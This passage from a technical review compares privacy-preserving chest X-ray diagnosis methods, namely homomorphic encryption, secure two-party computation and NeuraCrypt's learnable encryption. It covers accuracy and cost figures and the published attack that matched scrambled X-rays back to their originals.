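The error stays below 0.1 inside the range, but a strongly negative input outside it gives a large positive output, and that error carries into the next layer. The networks reduce this risk by rescaling values before each activation, but the rescaling factors come from the training images. An X-ray unlike those, such as a badly exposed one, could still push values out of range. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running encrypted networks on graphics processors, lists the behaviour of polynomial approximations on unusual inputs as a question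 for future work.

A polynomial of higher degree can approximate ReLU more closely, but it needs more multiplications in a row. Computing *x*² takes one, *x*⁴ takes two and *x*⁸ takes three. Each multiplication of two ciphertexts uses one of the limited levels. ResNet20, the 20-layer network that the team tested most thoroughly, has 19 activations one after another, so one extra multiplication in each uses 19 more levels. Once the levels run out, the operator has to bootstrap, and bootstrapping took a third of the running time in the pneumonia benchmark.

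### Where the accuracy is lost

The team tested three versions of ResNet20 on CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray collection, all on images compressed to the 32 by 32 grid.

| Version of ResNet20 | Micro AUROC | Macro AUROC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations, unencrypted | 0.924 | 0.890 | 0.715 |
| Polynomial activations, unencrypted | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.696 |
| Polynomial activations, encrypted | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.691 |

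The macro AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the individual labels. The micro AUROC is a single AUROC calculated from the pooled scores for all labels. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the network flags, and a perfect score is 1.

The polynomials and the encryption each lowered micro AUROC by 0.006. The macro figures suggest that the polynomials reduced performance more, since the polynomials lowered AUROC by 0.010 and F1 by 0.019, while encryption lowered each by 0.005.

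The measurable drop in AUROC under encryption is surprising, since encryption changed none of the 624 results in the pneumonia benchmark. AUROC falls only if scores change order, so the errors introduced by encryption must have been large enough to move some diseased cases below healthy ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the approximate arithmetic of CKKS. The size of those errors depends on the encryption settings, and the paper does not give the scale, modulus or security level.

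Errors of that size can occur in a deep encrypted network. *NPUFHE* (2026) ran ResNet20 on Huawei's Ascend processors and reports about 6.4 bits of precision in the encrypted result, an error of roughly 1 part in 86. The network's accuracy on small photographs fell from 92.41% to 92.21%.

The paper also does not explain how the encrypted network fitted into the available levels. Twenty layers of weights and 19 squarings need about 40 levels, and the team used TenSEAL, a library built on Microsoft's SEAL, which has no bootstrapping for CKKS. The team may have used a smaller scale, which makes room for more levels but causes larger errors. That would explain the lost accuracy, but this is a guess. Shah, Virani and Srivastava (2026), in *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision*, got around a different limit of TenSEAL by decrypting and re-encrypting the data between layers, which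 the client would have to do in a real service. The X-ray study's code is public, so an outsider could check what it does.

Compression itself reduces accuracy. The next table shows results for the unencrypted polynomial version of ResNet20 at four settings. The encoder divides the image's width and height by the compression factor.

| Compression factor | Compressed size | Numbers to encrypt | Micro AUROC | Macro AUROC |
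|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 × 128 × 2 | 32,768 | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 0.920 | 0.887 |
| 8 | 32 × 32 × 4 | 4,096 | 0.918 | 0.880 |
| 16 | 16 × 16 × 8 | 2,048 | 0.900 | 0.852 |

Compression by a factor of 8 removes seven-eighths of the numbers in an X-ray, and micro AUROC is 0.003 lower than at factor 2. Going to factor 16 only halves the numbers again and lowers micro AUROC by six times as much, so factor 8 was a sensible place to stop. The study has no result for uncompressed X-rays, so the table doesn't show how much compression by a factor of 2 had already lowered accuracy.

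A larger network can make up the loss. The best polynomial network in the study, which has 56 layers and an added module that adjusts the weight of each feature, reached 0.924 unencrypted, the same as ResNet20 with ordinary activations. But it would take longer to run under encryption, and the team reports encrypted results only for ResNet20, with and without the module.

### What the averages could hide

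Kim and colleagues chose to compress images by a factor of 8. In their example, some details of a lesion that survive compression by a factor of 4 look blurred at that setting. A chest X-ray covers about 40 centimetres, so in an image 256 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres. Each point of the compressed grid represents a square about 12 millimetres wide, which the encoder must describe with only four numbers. A 6-millimetre lung nodule would fill less than a quarter of that square.

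The blurred picture is only indirect evidence, because the classifier uses the compressed numbers, not the rebuilt image, and might detect traces of a nodule that the decoder smooths away. Accuracy for each label, or for lesions of different sizes, would settle the question, but the study gives only averages over all labels. The macro AUROC fell by 0.008 between factor 2 and factor 8. This could mean that every label became slightly worse, or that 13 labels stayed the same and the AUROC for small lesions fell by 0.11, which would matter a great deal to patients with such lesions.

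Micro AUROC can be even more misleading, because a model can raise it just by giving common findings higher scores than rare ones. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have finding A and one has finding B. A model that ignores the image and gives every patient the same high score for A and the same low score for B has an AUROC of only 0.5 for each finding, but a micro AUROC of 0.82. This is because almost all the positive cases belong to A and most of the negative ones to B.

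The problem appears in results on a second collection, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the re-identification study also used. The unencrypted polynomial ResNet20 had a respectable micro AUROC of 0.862 there, but a macro AUROC of 0.690 and a macro F1 of only 0.110. The best macro F1 among the 14 networks tested was 0.142. A network would average 0.110 over the 15 labels if it had an F1 of 0.55 on three of them and zero on the other twelve.

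The tests ran without encryption, so encryption didn't cause these low scores. A poorly chosen cut-off may partly explain them, because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the score above which the software flags a finding. A single cut-off for every label can be so high for rare findings that the network almost never flags them. A vendor could set a separate cut-off for each finding, but a macro AUROC of 0.690 would still be too low for a network to diagnose patients without a doctor.

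The test scores might be too high. Kim and colleagues describe ChestX-ray14 as having 112,120 subjects, but that is the number of X-rays, not patients. If they split the dataset by image rather than by patient, some patients had X-rays in both the training and test sets, the same leakage that makes the kidney results hard to trust. Leakage would affect the versions in the tables about equally, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the scores.

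### Leaving most of the network at the hospital

ResNet20 took 6.23 milliseconds per X-ray unencrypted and 76.9 seconds encrypted, about 12,300 times as long. That is within the usual range of thousands to tens of thousands of times, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. With compression by a factor of only 2, each X-ray took almost ten minutes.

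One way to save time is to run less of the network on encrypted data. In *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, October 2026), a trusted machine on the client's side, such as a hospital gateway, runs all but the last layer in plaintext. This turns the image into a list of 512 or 768 numbers, called features. The gateway encrypts the features and sends them to the operator, whose servers compute the last layer, a set of weighted sums, and return an encrypted score for each class.

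The operator doesn't compute any activation functions, so the design needs no polynomials or bootstrapping. The team tested it on five sets of non-medical images, ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. On every set, accuracy was the same with and without encryption (85.99% on ImageNet, for example), and no score was off by more than 0.04%. Each image took 57 to 185 milliseconds in total, including 18 to 74 for the encrypted part. The operator's keys took up 7 to 25 megabytes, compared with 23 gigabytes in the pneumonia benchmark.

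These figures are much better than those for the X-rays because the operator runs so little of the network. In ResNet34, which was used for the sets with nine or ten classes, the last layer has about 5,000 of the roughly 21 million weights, or 0.02%. For ImageNet, the remote share was just under 1% of a larger network. A machine that can run the rest of the network could compute the last layer itself in less time than it takes to encrypt the features.

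The design would also do little to protect a vendor's product, because the hospital would hold nearly all the weights and could work out the rest. Each score is a weighted sum of 512 features, plus a constant. The gateway knows the features and decrypts the score. With the features and scores of 513 suitable images, the hospital would have enough equations to solve for every weight in the last layer. The errors in the scores are tiny, which keeps the accuracy unchanged but also makes the equations easy to solve.

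This doesn't contradict the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who set out to protect images from a cloud provider, not a vendor's model from its customers. It does mean that a hospital using such a system would be doing most of the diagnosis itself. If it already has the network and a machine to run it, it could run the last layer too and send nothing to the cloud.

Other designs divide the work differently. Nguyen and colleagues describe a design by Lam and colleagues in which the client runs a public feature extractor and the operator runs a private network of one or two layers under encryption. The vendor then gives away nothing secret, and activations between the private layers would make their weights harder to work out. In *Split HE*, by Pereteanu and colleagues, the operator runs the beginning and end of the network under encryption and the client runs the larger middle part in plaintext.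 This keeps more of the model private, but data has to pass between client and operator several times and each image takes seconds.

Sending the features without encryption would be faster still, but they can contain enough information for an attacker to reconstruct the image. The compressed X-rays need encryption for the same reason, since the VQGAN's decoder can turn them back into images. Compression leaves much more of the diagnosis with the operator than *PRICE* does, because the hospital runs only a general-purpose encoder and the operator runs all the layers trained to recognise disease.

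### Running the whole network faster

Faster hardware and software would let the operator run more of the network without a long wait. Researchers often test ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs with three colour values per pixel. The compressed X-rays have the same grid with four numbers at each point, so ResNet20's times on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how long an X-ray would take.

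| Source | Network and approximate number of weights | Hardware | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet20, 0.3 million | Not reported | 76.9 s | 0.006 s |
| *NPUFHE* | ResNet20, 0.3 million | Huawei Ascend | 9.87 s | Not reported |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | ResNet20, 0.3 million | One Nvidia B200 | 0.46 s | 0.002 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | BERT-Base (text), 110 million | Eight Nvidia B200s | 8.8 s | 0.005 s on one B200 |
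| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama3-8B (text), 8 billion | Eight Nvidia B200s | 43 s to the first word | 0.02 s on one B200 |

At 0.46 seconds per image, a single graphics processor could classify about 7,900 compressed X-rays an hour, compared with 47 at the speed of the X-ray study. Jayashankar and colleagues' program gets much of its speed from combining many small operations into larger ones, which reduces the time needed to start tasks and move data. The encrypted network correctly classified 91.4% of the photographs, the same as the unencrypted one, even though it used an approximation of ReLU. No one has shown that the same would be true for X-rays, but the result suggests that the loss of accuracy from polynomial activations is avoidable if the operator can run more multiplications.

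More speed would also allow less compression. Kim and colleagues describe the running time as growing exponentially with the size of the compressed image, but in their figures the growth looks closer to proportional. Compressing by a factor of 2 leaves eight times as many numbers as compressing by a factor of 8, and took about eight times as long. If the same ratio held on a B200, an X-ray compressed by a factor of 2 would take about four seconds.

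Larger image networks are still slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite NeuJeans, a 2024 system by Ju, Park and colleagues. It took 56 seconds to classify an ImageNet photo with ResNet50, a network of about 25 million weights. Memory is also an obstacle, because the encrypted calculation needs the weights in an expanded form. This requires several hundred gigabytes for ResNet50 and 112 terabytes for Llama3-8B, according to Jayashankar and colleagues, who reduced the latter to just under one terabyte by storing repeated patterns only once.

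Encrypted language models have improved quickly too. On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted text. It produces two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the maximum prompt length as 128 tokens, which is shorter than many radiology reports.

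Converting a network by hand takes expertise in cryptography and hardware, but new tools automate part of the conversion. HEIR, a compiler from Google, turns a trained model into a program that runs on ciphertexts. Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), by a HEIR developer, links to four small working examples. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically divides an encrypted language model among several graphics processors, which programmers previously had to plan themselves.

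Dedicated chips could be faster still, but most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their eight B200 graphics processors with the published designs for three such chips. The B200s were about as fast as one of them, CraterLake, and 4.4 times slower than the fastest, a group of eight Cinnamon chips. None of the times for the dedicated chips were measured on physical hardware.

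In March 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip for fully homomorphic encryption, which The Stack describes as about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best ordinary processors at encrypted computation. That figure is near the top of the range in Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026), which quotes speedups of 1,074 to 5,547 times on seven basic operations. These speedups don't translate directly into a time for a whole network, which also has to move large ciphertexts and keys in and out of memory. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip more a proof of concept than a useful product at this stage.

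## A chest X-ray model run jointly by hospital and vendor

Under homomorphic encryption, the operator does nearly all the computing and has to replace ReLU with a polynomial. In secure two-party computation, the hospital and the vendor run the network together, each on its own machine, without seeing each other's data. The network can keep its ReLUs, but the two machines have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. When Soin and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays in 2021, the machines exchanged 60 gigabytes per image.

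### Splitting a number into two random ones

The method is based on additive secret sharing, which splits a number into two random shares that add up to it. As in CKKS, the arithmetic is modular. Suppose the modulus is 101, the hospital has a pixel value of 7 and the vendor has a weight of 6.

The hospital picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, and keeps it. It sends the vendor 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7, the pixel's value, when divided by 101. The vendor splits its weight into 87, which it keeps, and 20, which it sends to the hospital. The vendor can't learn anything about the pixel from 48, even with extra computing power, because every pixel value was equally likely to produce it.

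The hospital and vendor can add the pixel and the weight without exchanging messages. The hospital adds its two shares and gets 80. The vendor adds its shares, 48 and 87, and subtracts 101 to get 34. Adding 80 and 34 gives 114, and subtracting 101 again leaves 13, the sum of 7 and 6.

Multiplication is harder. The product in shares is (60 + 48) × (20 + 87), which includes the term 60 × 87. Only the hospital knows 60 and only the vendor knows 87, so neither can compute that term alone.

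The two parties solve this with a triple prepared in advance. It consists of two random numbers and their product, here 3, 5 and 15, all split into shares so that neither party knows them. Each party subtracts its share of 3 from its share of the pixel. They exchange the results and learn that the pixel is 4 more than the first number in the triple. In the same way, they learn that the weight is 1 more than the second. The product is then

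7 × 6 = (3 + 4) × (5 + 1) = 15 + 4 × 5 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 15 + 20 + 3 + 4 = 42.

Both parties know the differences, 4 and 1, so each only needs to multiply its shares of the triple by these numbers, which it can do alone.

| | Value | Hospital's share | Vendor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| Weight | 6 | 20 | 87 |
| Triple, first number | 3 | 50 | 54 |
| Triple, second number | 5 | 90 | 16 |
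| Triple, product | 15 | 33 | 83 |
| Pixel minus first number (revealed) | 4 | 10 | 95 |
| Weight minus second number (revealed) | 1 | 31 | 71 |
| Pixel × weight | 42 | 43 | 100 |

For the last row, the hospital computes 33 + 4 × 90 + 1 × 50 + 4 = 447, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 101. The vendor computes 83 + 4 × 16 + 1 × 54 = 201, which leaves 100. Only the hospital adds the final 4. The shares 43 and 100 add up to 143, which leaves 42.

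Revealing the 4 is safe because the vendor doesn't know the 3. But the parties can use each triple only once. If they used the same 3 to hide another pixel, the difference between the two revealed numbers would equal the difference between the two pixels.

### From one product to a whole network

Two parties can do this without a third party by using oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers several messages and the receiver gets one of its choice. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others.

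Suppose the hospital holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and wants to multiply it by the vendor's 6. The vendor picks a random number, say 30, and offers 30 if the bit is 0 and 36 if it is 1. In either case, subtracting 30 from the number the hospital receives gives the right product, so that number and the vendor's −30 are shares of the product. A longer number needs one transfer per binary digit and also makes each message longer, so the traffic grows roughly with the square of the number's length.

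Soin and colleagues used CrypTFlow2, a system from Microsoft Research that can compute a network's weighted sums either in this way or with homomorphic encryption. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) describes both methods. In the homomorphic one, the hospital encrypts its shares and sends them to the vendor, which applies the weights to the ciphertext, subtracts a random number and sends the result back. The hospital decrypts this result, which becomes its share of the answer, and the vendor keeps the random number as the other share. The traffic depends only on how many values enter and leave a layer, not on how many multiplications the layer contains, but the vendor must do much more computing.

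ReLU depends on whether a shared number is negative, which neither party can tell from its own share. The parties use a protocol for the "millionaires' problem", in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. CrypTFlow2 cuts the numbers into blocks of a few bits, compares the blocks by oblivious transfer and combines the results. The answer is also split into shares, so neither party learns which values ReLU set to zero. One ReLU on a 32-bit number takes about 410 bytes of messages, a tenth of what garbled circuits, an older method, needed.

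Every step is exact, so the scores match, down to the last bit, those of the same fixed-point network run without privacy protection. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of binary places, and converting the original network to this format can change its scores slightly.

The vendor's weights stay protected too. Soin and colleagues gave the hospital a program containing the network's structure but no weights, and they checked that it had none. The hospital learns the structure, the final scores and the number format. Rathee and colleagues acknowledge that the number format reveals a little about the weights. The values between layers stay split between the hospital and the vendor, so the hospital can't work out the last layer from its inputs and outputs, as it could with *PRICE*. It might still train a copy of the model from enough answers. CrypTFlow2 assumes that both parties are semi-honest,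 as does most work on secure inference, according to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026).

### 1,149 X-rays from seven sites

Soin and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers and 7 million weights, trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection. They tested it with and without CrypTFlow2 on 668 X-rays from 500 patients in CheXpert's private test set and on 481 X-rays from six hospitals and imaging centres in India, a set called CARING500. Several radiologists had labelled each image.

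The average AUROC was 0.89 on the CheXpert images and 0.90 on the Indian ones, in each case the same with and without protection. The cost was very different:

| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 0.3 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Data per X-ray | 0.3 MB (the image file) | 60 GB |

The protected run took 15 minutes, 3,000 times as long as the unprotected run, and moved 60 gigabytes of data, 200,000 times the size of the image file. The two machines were ordinary cloud servers with four processor cores each, joined by a 3-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending 60 gigabytes at that speed takes less than three minutes, so most of the 15 minutes was not spent sending data.

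### The enlarged hearts

The one exception to the identical scores was cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on the CheXpert images, where the AUROC was 0.88 without protection and 0.90 with it. There is no reason for protection to improve a model, so the increase is as puzzling as a decrease would be.

Soin and colleagues checked for such differences with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of scores. For cardiomegaly the p-value was 0.11, meaning two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much about 11% of the time. Because the p-value was above the usual limit of 0.05, they accepted the hypothesis that the distributions match and called the outputs "distributionally equivalent".

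That conclusion is too strong. A high p-value means that the test didn't detect a difference, but a real difference can go undetected when the sample is too small. Supporting equivalence would have required setting the largest tolerable difference beforehand, such as 0.01 in AUROC, and showing that the confidence interval for the difference lay within that limit.

The test also treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different patients. Comparing each patient's two scores directly would have been far more sensitive. It would also detect a swap of scores between two patients, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can't detect because the overall distribution stays the same.

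The test statistic for cardiomegaly was 0.076, which means that at some score, the share of patients at or below it differed by 7.6 percentage points between the two runs. If each of the 500 patients had one score, at least 38 of those scores crossed that point. On the Indian images, the largest statistic was 0.004, equivalent to about 2 of the 481 X-rays.

The scores may have moved only slightly, because the team rounded them to two decimals before the test. Their average squared error, called the Brier score, was 0.168 in both runs, which also suggests small changes. Another possible explanation is a copying error in the table, since the protected result for cardiomegaly is identical to the row above, including its confidence interval. But a copying error wouldn't explain why the test statistic was also largest for cardiomegaly.

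If CrypTFlow2 worked as designed, the cryptography didn't cause the difference. Conversion to fixed-point numbers is also an unlikely cause, because the scores changed little on the Indian images. The two runs may have differed in how the CheXpert images were prepared or how a patient's front and side views were combined, but the study doesn't explore this. The Indian results are the better evidence of fidelity.

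### 60 gigabytes or 3 terabytes

A year later, another team at Microsoft Research also ran DenseNet-121 under CrypTFlow2 on CheXpert images of 320 by 320 pixels. In *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference*, Ganesan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) reported 2.63 terabytes of communication per X-ray, more than 40 times the figure from Soin and colleagues.

The likely explanation is that the teams used different variants of CrypTFlow2. Ganesan and colleagues state that they used oblivious transfer. Soin and colleagues don't name their variant, but their appendix explains two-party computation with a homomorphic example. Rathee and colleagues measured both variants on DenseNet-121, with smaller images:

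| Source | Image width in pixels | Bits per number | Method for weighted sums | Data per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathee and colleagues | 224 | 32 | Homomorphic encryption | 38 GB |
| Rathee and colleagues | 224 | 32 | Oblivious transfer | 233 GB |
| Soin and colleagues | 320 | Not reported | Not reported | 60 GB |
| Ganesan and colleagues | 320 | 60 | Oblivious transfer | 2,630 GB |

An image 320 pixels wide has about twice as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide. Doubling the results of Rathee and colleagues therefore gives about 78 gigabytes for the homomorphic variant and 476 gigabytes for oblivious transfer. The figure of 60 gigabytes is much closer to the homomorphic estimate. Going from 32 to 60 bits should multiply the traffic of oblivious transfer by about 3.5, to roughly 1.7 terabytes, which accounts for most of the 2.63 terabytes.

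The 15-minute running time also fits, since sending 2.63 terabytes would have taken about an hour even with the 3-gigabit connection full in both directions.

The choice of variant matters most over ordinary connections. With both machines in western Europe, Rathee and colleagues ran DenseNet-121 in 371 seconds using oblivious transfer and 463 seconds using homomorphic encryption. When they moved one machine to the eastern United States, oblivious transfer took 38 minutes and homomorphic encryption took 19. A hospital with a 1-gigabit line would need at least 8 minutes to transfer 60 gigabytes in one direction, and almost 6 hours to transfer 2.63 terabytes.

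### Networks with fewer multiplications

Ganesan and colleagues reduced the traffic by changing the network instead of the cryptography. They found that weighted sums caused almost 99% of DenseNet-121's traffic. Each multiplication required 1.2 kilobytes of messages, while adding or reordering values required none. Removing every ReLU would have cut traffic by only 0.8%.

The team split the convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, into two steps. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and channels (parallel layers of values) at once. With a 3 by 3 filter and 32 output channels, this takes 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 multiplications for each input value. Combining the positions first and then the channels takes 9 + 32 = 41. The team also designed a building block, the X-operator, that replaces more of the multiplications with shuffling and addition.

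The Winograd algorithm leaves the network's answers unchanged. It computes a convolution with fewer multiplications and more additions. Producing a 5 by 5 patch with a 3 by 3 filter, for example, takes 49 multiplications instead of 225. On an ordinary processor this saves little, but here the extra additions require no messages between the hospital and the vendor.

| Network | Data per X-ray | Time | Average AUROC |
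|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2,630 GB | 25 min | 0.888 |
| DenseNet-121 with Winograd | 1,700 GB | 24 min | 0.888 |
| ResNet-18 with split convolutions | 212 GB | 3.5 min | 0.883 |
| ShuffleNetV2 with X-operator and Winograd | 85 GB | 1.5 min | 0.868 |

The smallest network needs over 30 times less data than DenseNet-121, and its AUROC is 0.02 lower. ResNet-18 looks like the better compromise, since it needs 12 times less data and its AUROC is only 0.005 lower. But these AUROCs come from 200 patients, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance.

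Even the smallest network needs 85 gigabytes of traffic, more than the 60 that Soin and colleagues needed for the full DenseNet-121. Switching to the homomorphic variant therefore appears to save more traffic than shrinking the network, and to do so without losing accuracy. Ganesan and colleagues expect their smaller networks to bring similar savings under homomorphic protocols, which would make the two approaches complementary, but they didn't test this.

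### What a helper makes easier

A third party can reduce the overhead much further, for example by supplying ready-made triples so that the hospital and vendor don't have to produce them together. According to Soin and colleagues, a system called PriMIA relies on such a helper. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues tested PriMIA on children's chest X-rays in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (2021). Several institutions used it to train a network without pooling their images, and the network classified X-rays about as well as networks trained locally without protection. The team then used the network for encrypted remote diagnosis.

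The helper must not collude with either party. In the example above, the helper knows the 3 because it made the triple, and the vendor sees the difference of 4, so together they can work out that the pixel is 7. Soin and colleagues argue that a third party also brings more contracts and compliance work, which would defeat part of the purpose. Their point is sound, though several of them helped develop CrypTFlow2, which competes with PriMIA.

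Adding a third party as a helper can make the computation much faster. Using the original CrypTFlow, three parties ran DenseNet-121 on photographs in 36 seconds with 10.5 gigabytes of traffic (Alvarez-Valle, Bhatu and colleagues, *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow*, 2020). Two parties using CrypTFlow2 on similar machines took ten times as long. The third party also made it feasible to protect against a malicious participant. According to *CrypTFlow* (2019), this protection raised the time for a photograph from about 30 seconds to about 2 minutes.

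Alvarez-Valle and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first secure segmentation of 3D images. A 3D U-Net, a network that labels every point in a volume, outlined tumours and nearby organs on pelvic CT scans for radiotherapy planning. Each scan took 1 hour and 57 minutes and used 557 gigabytes. The paper doesn't give the number of parties in this run, so these figures can't be compared directly with the two-party results.

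### Faster protocols since 2025

Newer protocols for two-party computation need much less time and data transfer for images of roughly clinical size, although the best results come from small networks and ordinary photographs. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) ran SqueezeNet on ImageNet photographs in 3.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and 2.8 seconds with a graphics processor, with 0.44 gigabytes of traffic. The homomorphic variant of CrypTFlow2 needed 59 seconds and 5.7 gigabytes for the same network, on older machines. Much of the gain comes from preparing the triples for comparisons before an image arrives.

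SqueezeNet is far smaller than DenseNet-121, so these times don't apply directly to the chest X-ray model. But they suggest that 15 minutes is an outdated estimate of how long the method needs.

Another way to save time is to protect only the part of the model that is worth protecting. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a chest X-ray service as its example. As in the design by Lam and colleagues, the hospital runs a public image network and encrypts the resulting features. The vendor then applies a small private network to the encrypted features. On general, biomedical and audio tasks, this took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and at most 10.8 megabytes, compared with about a minute for a fully encrypted ResNet50.

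A small private network is easier to copy than a large one. To limit this risk, Wei and colleagues take features from several depths of the public network instead of only the last layer. In their tests, access to the public part did not significantly help attackers copy the private part. The design works only if a general-purpose network detects the signs of disease well enough without further training, because adapting the public part would expose the vendor's work.

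Faster protocols must also handle queues, because many systems process images in batches. Letting an emergency patient jump ahead delays everyone else, in some systems by hours or days. In *Almost-Free Queue Jumping for Prior Inputs in Private Neural Inference*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fit the urgent image into unused space in the ciphertexts of a batch already under way, which cut the added overhead more than tenfold.

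### When 15 minutes is fast enough

Soin and colleagues argue that the calculation can save time overall, even at 15 minutes per image. A hospital and a vendor normally take weeks or months to sign the agreements needed before the vendor can run its model on the hospital's images. They may need far less negotiation if neither can see the other's data.

The argument is strongest for the intended use, testing a model before buying it. The hospital needs results for a few hundred old X-rays, and no patient is waiting. According to Microsoft's *EzPC*, a 2022 account of the same project, the Indian test set took five days to process one image at a time and cost less than $100. Running all the images in parallel would have taken 15 minutes. Secrecy also makes the test fairer, because a vendor that never sees the images can't train its model on them. The parties could agree to reveal only whether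 the model's accuracy exceeds a threshold.

Radiotherapy planning can also tolerate a delay. Alvarez-Valle and colleagues report that a scan usually takes a couple of days to reach the oncologist, who may then spend hours drawing outlines by hand. Two more hours of computing would make little difference.

A patient with a suspected stroke or collapsed lung can't wait 15 minutes for a result that an unprotected service delivers in under a second. Routine use is also difficult, because a hospital pays for the computing on every image, whereas it negotiates a contract only once. A department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would need 50 hours of computing daily on one pair of machines like those in the study, and would generate 12 terabytes of traffic.

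Nobody in the project measured how much negotiation the method would save. Soin and colleagues left a comparison of legal and computing costs to later work, and Microsoft said only that it hoped agreements and laws would come to reflect what the technology makes possible. The method would reduce only the delays caused by privacy concerns, which were just part of the total delay at the British hospitals that installed the spinal-fracture software.

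## Scrambled X-rays that could be matched to their originals

Homomorphic encryption and two-party computation made chest X-ray networks thousands of times slower. Learnable encryption avoids this slowdown because an ordinary neural network can work on the scrambled images at normal speed. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the idea to chest X-rays in NeuraCrypt, published in June 2021. By that August, another team had matched every scrambled image in NeuraCrypt's public challenge to its original.

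### A random network as the key

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, wanted hospitals to be able to publish X-rays that anyone could use for training but nobody could trace to a patient. The hospital fills a neural network with random weights, never trains it, and keeps the weights secret as its key. It then encodes each X-ray in five steps:

1. Cut the X-ray, which is 256 by 256 pixels, into 256 squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
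2. Pass each square through several layers of random weighted sums and ReLUs.
3. Add a random list of numbers that marks the square's position. Each position has its own list, which stays the same for every X-ray.
4. Apply a last random layer, which gives 2,048 numbers per square.
5. Shuffle the squares into a new random order for each X-ray.

The hospital publishes the encodings with the diagnoses, which stay readable. A network trained on them works only on X-rays encoded with the same key, so outsiders can build the network but can't use it without the hospital.

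The encoding did not measurably reduce accuracy. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five findings, using X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and from Stanford (CheXpert). The small differences in either direction are within the variation between training runs.

| Training images | Original X-rays | Encoded X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Both, with one shared key | 0.82 | 0.83 |
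| Both, with a separate key for each hospital | – | 0.82 |

The privacy claim rested on a proof about an ideal scheme, which would replace each X-ray with another chosen at random from those with the same diagnosis. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would then learn nothing beyond the diagnosis. Nobody can build this scheme without knowing every possible X-ray and its diagnosis, so Yala and colleagues used random networks as an approximation. They stated that the proof did not cover the approximation, and they tested the approximation with their own attacks, which failed. They called semantic security "overkill" for this purpose because the diagnoses were public.

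### From a slight resemblance to a perfect match

The team also challenged outsiders to match 14,643 chest X-rays to their encodings, which it released in a different order. Random guessing would get about one pair right. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on a single machine.

Random layers hide what a square looks like, but the average and spread of the encoded numbers still depend on how much its pixels vary. Pixels in a black corner are nearly equal, while those at the edge of a rib vary a lot. The attackers made their own random encoders to generate as many pairs of original and encoded squares as they wanted. They then trained networks on these pairs to predict from such statistics whether an encoded square came from a given original. The networks were right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for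 guessing.

Combining the weak clues from all 256 squares of an X-ray made it possible to tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an X-ray and an encoding belonged together. This was not enough to find the right X-ray among thousands, because even a test that wrongly accepted only 1% of the other originals would accept about 146 of them for each encoding. The first attempt at a full matching was right in only a few percent of cases.

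The attackers then used the position markers to undo the shuffling. Each position has the same marker in every X-ray, so two encoded squares from the same position resemble each other slightly, whatever they show. With the squares back in order, the attackers could compare images more accurately and match more of them correctly. After a few rounds, every match was right.

Matched pairs also reveal the key. Each pair gives about half a million known outputs of the secret network, so about 60 pairs are enough to determine its roughly 30 million weights. An attacker with a copy of the network could encode any X-ray and search the published data for the resulting encoding. Yala and colleagues had assumed that a leaked encoder would let an attacker turn the encodings back into images.

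### An attacker without the originals

In a reply printed with the attack, the NeuraCrypt team objected that someone who already has all the originals has no reason to attack, and that a realistic attacker would have only the encodings and some unrelated public X-rays. The team had set a second challenge for that situation, and it remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack needs some originals and that NeuraCrypt was safe for the time being where only the encodings are available.

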